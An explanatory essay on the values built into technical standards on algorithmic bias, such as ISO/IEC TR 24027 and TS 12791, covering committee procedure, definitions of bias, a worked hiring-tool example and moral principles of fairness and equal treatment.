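# The values behind technical standards on algorithmic bias

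## What a technical standard on bias is and where values enter it

A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed rules or guidelines for a product, service or activity. Standards cover things like paper sizes, bicycle helmet strength and how companies protect their data. Standards on algorithmic bias are newer. They cover systematic differences in how automated systems treat people or groups when making or supporting decisions about them, for example when software ranks job applicants or scores loan applications. They give organisations that build or use such software definitions of bias, methods for measuring and reducing it, and instructions on what to document.

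Much of a technical standard on bias is ordinary engineering. But a committee takes a position on what fairness requires when it decides which differences between groups count as bias, or how large a difference can be before somebody has to act, even if the published text contains only a formula. In *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards*, Andersdotter and Olejnik (2021) write that technology standards in general "are in fact not neutral from a values perspective".

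Companies also have less reason of their own to follow standards on bias than to follow many older standards. A railway company will adopt its neighbour's track gauge without outside pressure, because otherwise trains could not run between the two networks. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, contrast such compatibility standards with standards meant to limit harm to other people. A company whose hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants bears little of the harm itself, so the pressure to follow a standard has to come from a law, a customer or the company's concern for its reputation. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported that weak incentives keep adoption of international AI standards low, with a few exceptions.

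### Who writes standards, and how they agree

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) dominate international work on the subject and run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, also run a joint AI committee. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes standards too. Guidance on AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, often serves a similar purpose.

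Most of the people who draft technical standards are experts rather than officials. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe the European and international standards bodies as private associations of experts. Experts join through a national body, usually with an employer paying the membership fee, and can then ask for a place in a European or international working group. They come from companies, research institutes and public establishments, and some represent only themselves. Industry is the largest group taking part in ISO's work, which is one reason critics question the right of such committees to settle matters of fairness.

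*Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out how a draft becomes an International Standard. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's active members that vote, and at least four or five of those members have to supply experts. A working group writes a draft, and the national bodies comment on it. Once the committee's chair judges that there is consensus, the draft goes to all national bodies for a twelve-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the active members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, another vote usually follows under the same rule.

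In standards committees, consensus has a weaker meaning than in everyday use. The entry *consensus* (2013) in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues by "any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take every party's views into account. The agreement need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, who the concerned interests are and whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership has to try in good faith to resolve it, but can record the objection and proceed. The objectors can appeal.

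ISO/IEC count a negative vote only if technical comments accompany it. A national body that considers a way of measuring bias unjust therefore has to express its objection as a technical comment, for example by proposing a different measure or a narrower scope. Moral disagreement can enter the process this way, but a reader of the finished standard may never learn of it.

### Reports, specifications and standards

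People loosely call many documents "standards", but these documents differ in authority. A Technical Report is informative. It can describe the state of the art or the results of a survey, but ISO/IEC forbid it to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, and a simple majority is enough to publish it. Values can still enter through a report, because later drafters may adopt its definition of bias or its set of measures.

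A Technical Specification can contain requirements. Committees use one when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet get the agreement a full standard needs. Two-thirds of the active members voting must approve it. ISO says it publishes these specifications for immediate use and feedback, intending that they may later become International Standards. Competing specifications on one subject can coexist if none conflicts with an existing International Standard, so two specifications could embody different views of fairness.

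A full standard, which ISO and IEC call an International Standard, has been through the whole sequence of drafts and votes described above. The documents on bias that CEN and CENELEC have so far adopted from ISO and IEC have not been through the whole sequence. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, points out that these documents rank below full standards.

None of these documents is binding unless a law or a contract refers to it. The European Union has a special mechanism for this, the harmonised standard. As Gornet and Maxwell describe it, EU legislation states in general terms what a product has to achieve, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a European standards body to work out how. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that anyone who follows the standard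 meets the legal requirements it covers.

A company can prove compliance in another way, but that costs more and carries more risk, and Gornet and Maxwell consider harmonised standards close to obligatory in practice. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that they form part of EU law. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, relies on this mechanism for systems it classes as high-risk. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that a standard on quality management became the first under the Act to reach the Official Journal, on 14 October 2026. The planned standard on bias was still a draft, which opened for public comment that month.

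### What a requirement can contain

What a standard requires of its readers depends on its verbs. The drafting rules in ISO/IEC *Directives, Part 2* (2021) reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A requirement states a criterion that someone can verify objectively and that an organisation has to meet in full to claim conformity. A recommendation presents a course of action as particularly suitable without ruling out others. If a standard contains the sentence "The provider shall compare selection rates across groups", a provider that skips the comparison cannot claim conformity, but it could if the sentence used "should". Drafters use "may" for permissions and reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a country's laws.

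Several of these drafting rules limit how a value can appear as a requirement. ISO and IEC allow only requirements that someone can verify, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective, which would also rule out "sufficiently fair". They also keep legal requirements out of their documents, so a committee cannot copy a country's discrimination law into a "shall" sentence. A value statement such as "systems should treat people fairly" can appear in an introduction, but to make it a requirement, the committee has to rewrite it as something an auditor can check.

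There are two main ways to do that. A performance requirement sets a level that a measured result has to reach, while a process requirement obliges an organisation to carry out an activity and record it. ISO/IEC prefer performance requirements wherever possible. In their example, drafters should require a table to pass tests of stability and strength rather than to have four wooden legs, which is a matter of design. They also say that drafters should not normally regulate how a manufacturer makes a product when a test of the finished product is enough, although there are exceptions, such as pressure vessels, where the manufacturing itself may need inspection.

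For a hiring tool, a performance requirement might read, "The selection rates of any two groups shall differ by no more than five percentage points." (The figure is illustrative.) A process requirement might read, "The provider shall identify the groups at risk, compare their selection rates and record its reasons for accepting any difference." An auditor can check whether a provider meets either requirement. But a provider can meet the process requirement despite a very large difference, as long as it has made the comparison and recorded its reasons. The performance requirement limits the difference but doesn't require the provider to ask who is at risk.

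CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a European draft standard sent to national members for enquiry, provides an example from a related subject. According to the scope that BSI published for comment, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", leaving providers to set those themselves.

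Committees have practical reasons to write requirements to measure and document bias. ISO and IEC want standards that countries can adopt without change, and they exclude limiting values of purely local importance. Roberts and Ziosi note that discrimination law varies widely between jurisdictions. A numerical limit taken from one country's law would be hard to fit into an international standard, but almost every country can accept a duty to measure and document.

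### From a value to a record

Words such as "equality" and "dignity" are too open for standards work as they stand. Andersdotter and Olejnik argue that standards can serve such values only after legislators have spelled out more concretely what obligations follow from them. Even then a good deal remains to be decided. Between a value and a file that an auditor can open lie a series of choices:

1. Value: someone decides what people are owed, for instance that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances.
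2. Definition of bias: someone decides which differences in treatment count as bias and which ones the system needs in order to do its job.
3. Fairness measure: someone chooses the quantity to compare between groups or individuals, such as the share selected or the share wrongly rejected.
4. Threshold: someone decides how large a difference in that quantity is still acceptable.
5. Test: someone chooses the data, the groups and the conditions under which to measure the system.
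6. Record: someone decides what to write down, how long to keep it and who can see it.

Who makes these choices varies. A legislature may choose the value, a standards committee the definition, and the company that sells the system nearly everything else. A standard can fix any of these choices or leave it open, but if it leaves the threshold open, the company still has to pick one, or act as if it had.

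### A hiring tool in numbers

Suppose a tool screens job applications and selects some applicants for interview. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which might be men and women or people of different ethnic origins.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 80 | 24 |
| Unqualified but selected | 20 | 14 |
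| Qualified but rejected | 20 | 6 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 80 | 56 |

In testing, a "positive" is a case that the tool selects, and a "negative" is one that it rejects. A true positive is a qualified applicant whom the tool selects (80 in group A, 24 in group B), and a false positive is an unqualified applicant whom it selects (20 in A, 14 in B). A false negative is a qualified applicant whom it rejects (20 in A, 6 in B), and a true negative is an unqualified applicant whom it rejects (80 in A, 56 in B).

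The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property the tool is meant to predict, which here is being qualified. It is 100 out of 200 in group A, or 50%, and 30 out of 100 in group B, or 30%. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, whether or not the decision is correct. The tool selects 80 + 20 = 100 of the 200 applicants in A, or 50%, and 24 + 14 = 38 of the 100 applicants in B, or 38%.

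Anyone with a list of the tool's decisions and the applicants' groups can calculate the selection rates. Calculating the base rates requires knowing who is qualified, and an employer seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Someone also has to decide what "qualified" means, and a different definition could change every row of the table except the first. The example treats the definition as settled and the counts as correct.

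### The main documents

- ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021): Technical Report
- ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024): Technical Specification
- IEEE 7003 (2024): full standard
- NIST SP 1270 (2022): special publication of a US government agency
- prEN 18283 (2026): draft European Standard

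## What standards mean by bias

*Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) traces both the neutral and the critical meaning of "bias" to the sixteenth century. In the 1560s, bowls players used the word for balls with extra weight on one side, which roll in a curve. By the 1570s it also meant a one-sided tendency of the mind and, at first mainly in law, prejudice.

People who write about algorithms now use "bias" to mean at least three things. The first is statistical error, a consistent gap between an estimate and the true value, as when a bathroom scale always shows two kilograms too much. The second is a systematic difference in treatment, which is any regular difference in how a system handles two groups, whether or not anybody objects. The third is an unfair disadvantage, a difference that wrongs the people it leaves worse off. Each meaning leads to a different judgment of the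 hiring tool from the previous section.

| Concept | What to compare | Result for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | Applicants selected and applicants qualified | 100 and 100 in group A, 38 and 30 in group B |
| Difference in treatment | Selection rates | 50% in group A, 38% in group B |
| Unfair disadvantage | Depends on what applicants are owed | Qualified applicants have an 80% chance of selection in either group |

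Checking for statistical error would show that the tool overestimates group B, while checking for differences in treatment would show that it selects group A more often. Judging whether it unfairly disadvantages anyone requires a view of what applicants are owed. The tool does well if equally qualified applicants should have equal chances. But if group B has fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools, some people would still call the outcome unfair.

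### How ISO and IEC define bias and fairness

ISO and IEC chose the widest of these concepts. The Technical Report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". A note defines treatment as any kind of action, including perception, observation, representation, prediction and decision. The definition of bias does not mention error, harm or injustice. It applies to a program that sorts galaxies for astronomers as well as to one that sorts job applicants.

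ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary for AI standards, contains the same definition. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), reproduces the international text unchanged, and national standards bodies in 34 countries had until December 2023 to withdraw any conflicting standards. TR 24027 separately defines statistical bias as a consistent numerical offset in an estimate relative to the true value, wording that ISO/IEC took from a standard on the strength of ceramics.

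ISO/IEC justify the wide definition by saying that machine learning works by picking up systematic differences, and that a program that classifies things has to treat some differently from others. If it treated all subgroups equally, they argue, it would have to give every case the same label. This is true only if "subgroups" includes groups such as "applicants with relevant experience". If the subgroups are men and women, a hiring tool can select both at the same rate and still reject some of each.

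TR 24027 is less consistent about fairness. Clause 5.1 describes it as treatment, behaviour or an outcome that "respects established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Clause 5.3 leaves the term undefined, because what people consider fair varies across cultures, generations, places and political opinions. The description in clause 5.1 would not work well as a definition, because readers must already know what is unjust to apply it, and a society's established norms may be what its critics call unfair.

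Clause 5.3 lists effects that people can perceive as unfair, rather than giving a definition. A system can withhold opportunities or resources from some people, work less well for them, reinforce stereotypes, demean people, or represent some groups too much, too little or not at all.

ISO/IEC intend "bias" for the inputs and building blocks of a system and "fairness" for its outcomes and effects on society, but they do not keep to this division. Their note on treatment covers decisions, which are outcomes. In the clause on measurement, they call a system "sufficiently fair (or 'unbiased')" if differences between groups stay within a small margin. By their formal definition, hardly any working classifier is unbiased. A company that describes its product as unbiased under TR 24027 must therefore be using the word in a narrower sense, which a customer would have to ask the company to explain.

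### Definitions that include a judgement

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) includes a moral judgement in its definition of bias, calling a computer system biased only if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A random fault that makes a program refuse someone a loan is not bias in this sense, because it is not systematic. A credit program that turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills is not biased either, since a lender has good reason to avoid them. But a program that gives people low ratings because their surnames suggest a particular ethnic origin is biased, since surnames are not a fair basis for a credit decision.

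ISO/IEC would call both credit programs biased and then ask which bias is a problem. Friedman and Nissenbaum have to answer that question before they can call either program biased.

NIST Special Publication 1270 (2022) sorts bias by where it arises. Systemic bias comes from the procedures and practices of institutions, which can favour some social groups and hold back others even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Human bias comes from errors in the way people think, alone or in groups. Statistical and computational bias comes from data and methods, for example a sample that does not represent the population. These categories do not match the three concepts above one to one, though systemic bias is close to unfair disadvantage and statistical bias is a form of error.

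TR 24027 also sorts bias by source, into human cognitive bias, data bias and bias from engineering decisions. Smith counts 23 types of bias in the report. ISO/IEC place societal bias under human cognitive bias and explain it as a cognitive bias that many individuals in a society share. They treat systemic bias, including systemic racism, as a form of societal bias, whereas NIST has a separate category for institutional bias.

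If bias comes from how individuals think, training the developers or having a second person check the data labels seems sensible. But if it comes from an institution's rules, the system will still reproduce the disadvantage even when everyone on the project is free of prejudice. The institution may then have to change what the system predicts, or stop using it.

### Desired bias and unwanted bias

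Nearly every useful system is biased in the ISO/IEC sense, so ISO/IEC needed another term for the biases that call for action. The introduction to TR 24027 calls a bias "desired" if the system needs it to meet its objectives, and "unwanted" if the objectives do not include it. However, the report's list of terms has no entry for "unwanted bias".

Taken literally, this lets whoever sets the objectives decide what counts as desired. If an employer told a developer to build a tool that prefers men, that preference would become one of the objectives and so would count as desired. ISO/IEC is very unlikely to have meant this, and elsewhere in the report they judge bias by its effects, which they sort into positive, neutral and negative.

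The drafters' example of a neutral effect is a self-driving car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants but avoids both equally well. Their examples of positive and negative effects both include hiring tools that favour one gender. They class the effect as positive when developers add the preference to make up for a group's historical under-representation in a profession. Although the list of examples looks neutral, the drafters took a position on whether past under-representation justifies a preference now, a moral question on which people and legal systems disagree.

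An annex to TR 24027 uses two invented lenders to show how much depends on the standard someone picks. Loan officers at the first lender used to reject 25% of applications from immigrants. Before testing a model, the lender decides that immigrants and non-immigrants may differ by at most two percentage points, both in rejection rates and in the share of creditworthy applicants accepted. An early version rejects 20% of immigrants and 10% of non-immigrants, which is better than the loan officers did but fails because the gap is ten points. A later version rejects 12% and 10%, passes both comparisons and counts as unbiased.

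The second lender compares only rejection rates and allows a difference of one percentage point. Its model rejects 30% of each group, so it passes. But it rejects 15 of 80 creditworthy immigrants, or 19%, compared with 5 of 70 creditworthy non-immigrants, or 7%. ISO/IEC call this model unbiased "according to their choice of metric and threshold". They add that the lender's decision could be quite controversial and expose the lender to accusations of discrimination.

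### Where the standard of judgement comes from

Clause 8.2 of TR 24027 covers the stage before anyone builds a system and gives the report's fullest answer to who should want or not want a bias. It first lists outside sources of requirements: human rights, equality and indigenous rights instruments, laws for particular sectors, data protection law and competition law. It then lists reasons from inside the organisation, such as its own goals and policies, moral or cultural values, and the wish to protect its reputation. The list has no order of priority, so it doesn't help an organisation decide what to do when its moral values conflict with protecting its reputation.

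The Technical Report is more definite about whom to consult. It extends the term "stakeholder" to people whom a system affects only indirectly. It says that identifying who could be affected in theory is typically not enough without hearing from those people. Asking one member of the group who happens to work on the design team is often not enough either, because one person cannot always represent the range of views in a group. These are also value judgements about who deserves a hearing, but a Technical Report cannot make them requirements.

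Annex C connects the work on bias to ISO 26000, ISO's guidance on social responsibility. The annex has tables for society, an organisation's governing body, its management and a single project, and the measures chosen at one level often become the objectives of the next. At the level of society, the objective, drawn from human rights, is to prevent discrimination, protect vulnerable groups, and secure economic, social and cultural rights. Suggested measures include having AI systems tested independently and involving affected groups in their design.

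The governing body's objective has become "fairness", and its measures are to set up an ethics review board and identify the relevant law. Managers are to collect and document technical methods for measuring and reducing bias. Project staff are to pass new ethical dilemmas upwards, for example to the ethics review board, and the listed measures include terminating the project.

The annex is useful because it shows how a human right gradually becomes an office task. It also allows that the right response to bias may be not to build the system, an option that a list of technical remedies would leave out. But it gives no guidance on how the ethics board should decide the difficult cases referred to it, and the board has to work with the same undefined word, "fairness".

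### From description to requirements

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, is a Technical Specification, so it can contain requirements. It covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number. National bodies voted on the final draft between June and September 2024, and the version published that October has the same clause headings and definition of an at-risk group. Like TR 24027, it has no entry for "unwanted bias".

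Under the final draft, ISO/IEC require an organisation to start by identifying stakeholders and to keep doing so throughout the development of a system. It should consider anyone whom unwanted bias could foreseeably help or harm, not just users and customers. Organisations that deploy or operate a system also have to consider the people it makes decisions about and the people whose data was used to train it. For example, if an online chess program learned from tournament games, the players of those games count as stakeholders.

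The next task is to find the at-risk groups. The specification defines an at-risk group as a "subset of stakeholders that can be adversely affected by unwanted bias". It does not list protected characteristics. A group can consist of people who share several traits, such as older women, and the organisation has to consider groups in the data even if the data do not identify their members.

The definition is circular in practice. An organisation has to know which biases are unwanted to find the groups at risk, and it often learns that a bias is unwanted by noticing who suffers from it. A law, a complaint or earlier research can break the circle, but the judgement about which biases are unwanted then comes from that source.

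Before it evaluates the system, the organisation has to set acceptance criteria. It chooses appropriate tolerances for "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed, and justifies them in writing. Criteria for the system's outputs have to be quantitative. If functional correctness differs between groups, the organisation has to tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why.

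This shifts the focus from differences in treatment to differences in accuracy. The hiring tool decides correctly in 160 of 200 cases in group A and 80 of 100 in group B, or 80% for both. If its provider measures functional correctness as the share of correct decisions, the provider finds no difference to explain, even though the selection rates are 12 points apart. The provider could choose a measure that shows the gap, but the specification does not require this.

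The organisation must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must state whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The clause on acceptance criteria has no rule for cases where they are not.

The requirements for treating bias are less strict. An organisation that finds bias in its training data has to consider adjusting the data, and it should have mechanisms to deal with the risks it has identified. The specification lists many techniques, such as collecting more data on under-represented groups, training a model to reduce errors and group differences at the same time, or training separate models for different groups.

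Testing covers the training data, the model and the complete system. The organisation has to compare functional correctness across groups, record why it chose its measures, and decide whether the differences meet the criteria it set earlier. It also has to test extreme inputs for each at-risk group.

If the training data lack a label for group membership but the organisation can work out who belongs to an at-risk group, it has to add that information for the data checks. In the drafters' example, a credit model does not use gender, but the lender can still collect it to test for bias. A lender that does not know which applicants are women cannot find out whether its model fails them. In requiring this, the drafters took a side against people who think institutions should not record such traits at all, because of privacy or a belief in treating everyone without regard to group.

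### What "agnostic of context" means

The introduction to ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes the treatment techniques as "agnostic of context". The original proposal, which appears in AI Standards Hub's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2023), has a longer version: "agnostic of context, for example fairness". So the proposers regarded fairness as part of the context in which somebody uses a technique, rather than part of the technique itself.

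This is reasonable for the mathematics. A method that gives more weight to under-represented cases works the same way whether the cases are women, people over 60 or left-handed people. It would also work for a developer who wanted to help an already advantaged group. The specification does not identify which group deserves the correction.

TS 12791 also does not settle disputes about the techniques themselves. Using separate models for different groups can improve accuracy for a small group whose data follow different patterns, but someone who believes that equal treatment means one rule for everybody will still object. TS 12791 lists the method as an option but does not address that objection.

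The specification is close to neutral about which outcome is fair, but it contains definite values about how an organisation should reach and justify its own answer. To claim conformity, a company has to consider people who are not its customers, explain unequal accuracy and test for group differences, even if it thinks none of this is important.

### Can a standard leave the judgement to its user?

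ISO and IEC define bias neutrally in their standard and leave the user to decide what is unwanted. Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a national specification numbered DS/PAS 2500-3, makes this division even clearer. It makes readers responsible for determining which biases are wanted, unwanted or neutral, and offers no guidance on what is fair. Its purpose is to give them a basis for an informed decision in light of the law and their own values.

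The reasons in the Danish specification and TR 24027 fit together into an argument:

1. Any system that sorts people has to treat some of them differently, so a difference in treatment is not wrong in itself.
2. Whether a system treats groups differently is a question of fact, which people with different moral views can settle by the same measurement.
3. Whether a difference is acceptable depends on the use, the place and the law.
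4. A committee that writes for many countries and industries cannot know all of these circumstances.
5. The organisation that uses the system does know them, and is responsible for the results.
6. Therefore the standard should define bias as a systematic difference and leave it to the organisation to judge which differences are unwanted.

The starting point and the claim that context matters are both hard to dispute. ISO/IEC give the example of age, which may be unacceptable as a factor in hiring but essential when doctors assess a treatment. The claim about facts is weaker. People can measure whether a tool selects two groups at different rates, but only after someone has chosen the groups and decided to compare selection rates. As in the hiring tool example, another choice can reverse the result. The claim about the organisation is weaker still. A company usually knows its product and its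 market, but it may know little about the lives of the people it rejects, and it has a stake in the answer.

Doctors use different haemoglobin limits for women and men when they diagnose anaemia, so a diagnostic model that ignored sex would misjudge some patients. ISO/IEC would say that a model using both limits is biased, but that the bias is desired. Friedman and Nissenbaum would not call it biased, because there are good grounds for the difference. ISO/IEC's neutral definition lets people describe the difference without condemning it. But this case is easy because almost everyone agrees that patients should get a correct diagnosis, so users can make the value judgement the definition leaves out without noticing.

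Bias is much harder to classify when a model accurately reflects an unjust past. Suppose a bank's model predicts defaults correctly for every group, and one group defaults more often because earlier discrimination kept its members out of well-paid work. The bank then refuses loans to members of this group more often, but this bias appears to be desired because it serves the bank's objective of accurate prediction. Yet ISO/IEC list societal bias, which includes the learning of historical patterns, among the sources of unwanted bias, so TR 24027 supports classifying the same bias as either desired or unwanted.

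The report's own example, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, does not raise the hardest part of this problem. The tool learns from records of arrests and convictions, and if the police arrest members of one group too often, the records overstate how often that group commits crimes. Better data would at least help there, but the bank's data are already correct. Somebody has to decide whether the bank should bear part of the cost of an injustice it may not have committed. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition makes clear that this is a moral question but does not answer it either, since people can disagree about whether the risk of default is a fair ground for refusal in such circumstances.

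The remaining case is a system that is equally bad for everyone. ISO/IEC give the example of a hiring policy that rejects every candidate. They call it unbiased because it makes no distinctions, but note that qualified people would see it as unfair. It would also be unbiased under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, since it favours nobody. A buyer therefore can't assume that a system is good because it meets either definition of unbiased.

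Even a policy of rejecting everyone is equal in only one respect. If the hiring tool rejected all 300 applicants, its decisions would be correct only for the unqualified ones, who make up 100 of the 200 people in group A (50%) and 70 of the 100 in group B (70%). Under TS 12791, a provider that measured functional correctness this way would have to explain the difference of 20 percentage points. The policy treats everyone identically but is much less accurate for group A, so whether it is biased under a neutral definition depends on which kind of treatment someone chooses to compare.

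Critics of the neutral approach can object more generally that the word "unwanted" brings back the judgement that the definition of bias left out. The main duties in TS 12791 apply to unwanted bias, because a duty to treat every systematic difference would make no sense. An organisation must judge some differences to be bad before it can start on most of the clauses, so the neutral definition does little to determine what the organisation has to do.

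The objection is more serious when the definition depends on the user's intention. Danish Standards uses "difference in treatment" as a neutral term and reserves "discriminatory" for differences that are "neither intentional nor purposeful". By that wording, an employer who deliberately excluded women would not be discriminating, although this is among the plainest cases of discrimination. The Danish specification and the ISO/IEC documents do tell readers to consider the law, so none of them permits this. But the law then supplies the value, and the definition does not fill any gaps in the law.

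Defenders can reply that an international document needs a definition with as little moral content as possible. A full standard has to win votes from countries with different discrimination laws and ideas of fairness. If the committee wrote "unfair" into the definition, the vote might fail. It might also pass because each country read the word in its own way, and the disagreement would only come out later, when an auditor in one country rejected what an auditor in another had accepted.

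The thin definition has spread. Besides the European adoption, Singapore Standards eShop's *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026) lists an identical Singaporean edition of the report. These adoptions don't prove that a definition with more moral content would have failed, because there is no sign that anyone put one to a vote.

The reply is convincing for vocabulary, because engineers, lawyers and affected groups benefit from a word for differences they can measure before they agree on what to do about them. It is less convincing as a defence of leaving "unwanted" undefined. A committee could avoid choosing one moral view and still require each organisation to name the law, policy or principle by which it calls a difference acceptable. TS 12791 comes close to this by requiring organisations to justify their acceptance criteria and record why they chose a measure, but they can meet those requirements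 with purely technical reasons.

If a standard used Friedman and Nissenbaum's word "unfairly", a company that wanted to keep a difference between groups would have to defend the difference as fair, not just show that it served the company's objectives. Two committee members could still accept the word and disagree about the hiring tool.

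## Fairness and equal treatment as moral principles

An organisation deciding which biases are unwanted can consult the many lists of AI principles that governments, companies and professional bodies have published, most of them since 2016. Nearly all of these lists mention fairness or something close to it, but few explain what it requires.

### What the lists of principles agree on

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviews 84 sets of guidelines. Justice and fairness appeared in 68 of them, second only to transparency, which appeared in 73. No principle appeared in all 84. The figure of 68 overstates the agreement because the category covered many related terms, including consistency, equality, diversity, accessibility and redress, so a document that mentioned only a right to appeal would have counted.

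Among the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, some explained justice as respect for diversity, some as equality, and others as a chance to challenge decisions or as fair access to AI and its benefits. Companies wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness and unwanted bias. Jobin and colleagues also found that more than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, and that no African or South American country had issued one.

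One of the best-known lists of AI principles, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, has eight general principles, including human rights, well-being and competence, but none called fairness. Another, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024), lists equality, non-discrimination, fairness and social justice in a single sentence. It defines "AI system" and "stakeholders" but none of those four terms.

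The EU's expert group on AI wrote that fairness has "both a substantive and a procedural dimension" (quoted in *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). The substantive dimension covers discrimination and the distribution of benefits and costs, and the procedural one covers people's ability to contest decisions. In its 2021 recommendation, UNESCO extends fairness to relations between countries, asking the most technologically advanced to help the least advanced share in the benefits of AI.

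A government could endorse all four texts without deciding whether it is fair for a hiring tool to select 50% of one group and 38% of another. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) is more definite. It calls on member states to compensate for disadvantages that individuals have suffered and mentions positive action as a way to help people take full part in society. Anyone who thinks fairness means identical treatment would have to reject part of the recommendation.

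Moral philosophers have developed the alternatives in more detail. Binns (2017) argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that "fairness" in this field is best understood as a placeholder for several ideas about equality. The hiring tool from the first section, which selects 100 of 200 applicants in group A and 38 of 100 in group B, is a convenient test of these ideas.

### Treating like cases alike

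The simplest principle is that two people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same decision. Anyone who treats them differently has to point to a relevant difference. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who divided this idea into a constant part, "Treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion for deciding which cases are alike.

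Whether the hiring tool treats like applicants alike depends on what makes applicants alike. If they are alike when they are equally qualified, the tool often violates the principle, since it rejects 26 qualified people while selecting 34 unqualified ones. If they are alike when their applications contain the same information, a tool with fixed rules can never violate it, because identical applications get identical scores. Under either definition, the gap between the groups is not a problem in itself.

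Critics say the principle of treating like cases alike is empty because it doesn't specify which differences are relevant. An employer who believed that ethnic origin was relevant to the job could reject every member of a minority with perfect consistency. Machine learning makes this worse, because almost any attribute correlates with something and can therefore look relevant. Defenders reply that consistency is still valuable because it lets people know what to expect, stops officials from favouring their relatives, and requires anyone who draws a distinction to give a reason for it. That is a reasonable defence of consistency as one part of fairness, but another principle is needed to determine which reasons are good.

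### Ignoring protected characteristics

One popular principle of equal treatment is that decision-makers must never use protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin, as reasons for a decision. Under this principle, a hiring tool is acceptable as long as it does not use group membership, and selection figures alone cannot show whether it does. Adding points to one group's scores to close a gap in selection rates would be wrong, because the adjustment would depend on group membership.

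The approach has had successes. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) discusses blind auditions, in which the judges cannot see the performers, and the US "Ban the Box" campaign to stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Both keep decision-makers from dismissing people before looking at what they can do.

Deleting a protected characteristic from the data does not remove its influence, because other data can act as a proxy for it. Arif Khan and colleagues point to experiments in which software reconstructed protected characteristics from the remaining information. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore defines equal treatment more strictly, requiring that a model's internal logic not depend on group membership, directly or indirectly. Ferrara describes a model that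 favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel out, so the selection rates match, but the model still judges the groups by different rules.

The strict version also has a problem where ethnic origin correlates with schooling, address and work history, because an employer who removed every trace of origin might have little left to judge applicants by. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* adds that the remaining criteria, usually described as merit, are not neutral either, because the definition of a good employee depends on somebody's values.

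Supporters of blindness can answer that the rule applies to making decisions, not to checking them. In ISO/IEC's example, a lender keeps gender out of its credit model but collects it for testing. This reduces the danger that bias goes unnoticed, but it does not help an employer who has found a gap and can close it only by taking group membership into account.

### Equality of opportunity

Formal equality of opportunity means that positions are open to everyone and go to the best qualified applicants, judged only by relevant qualifications. Under this principle, the hiring tool's faults are its 60 wrong decisions, and the gap in selection rates is acceptable because group B has proportionally fewer qualified applicants.

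Arif Khan and colleagues argue that the principle also requires a test to be equally valid for every group. Their example is the SAT, a US college admission test, which they say overestimates the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and underestimates that of students who cannot. The hiring tool meets this requirement if validity means the share of correct decisions, which is 80% in both groups.

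The main objection to formal equality of opportunity is that it ignores what happens before and after the competition. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that lets anyone compete to become a warrior, although only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The contest satisfies formal equality of opportunity, but hardly anyone would call that society fair. The winners then get more training and experience, which gives them an even greater advantage in the next contest.

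Arif Khan and colleagues apply this to investment banking. If banks give women smaller portfolios and slower promotions, women will later lose senior jobs to men who do have stronger records, and the original discrimination will be hard to see. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

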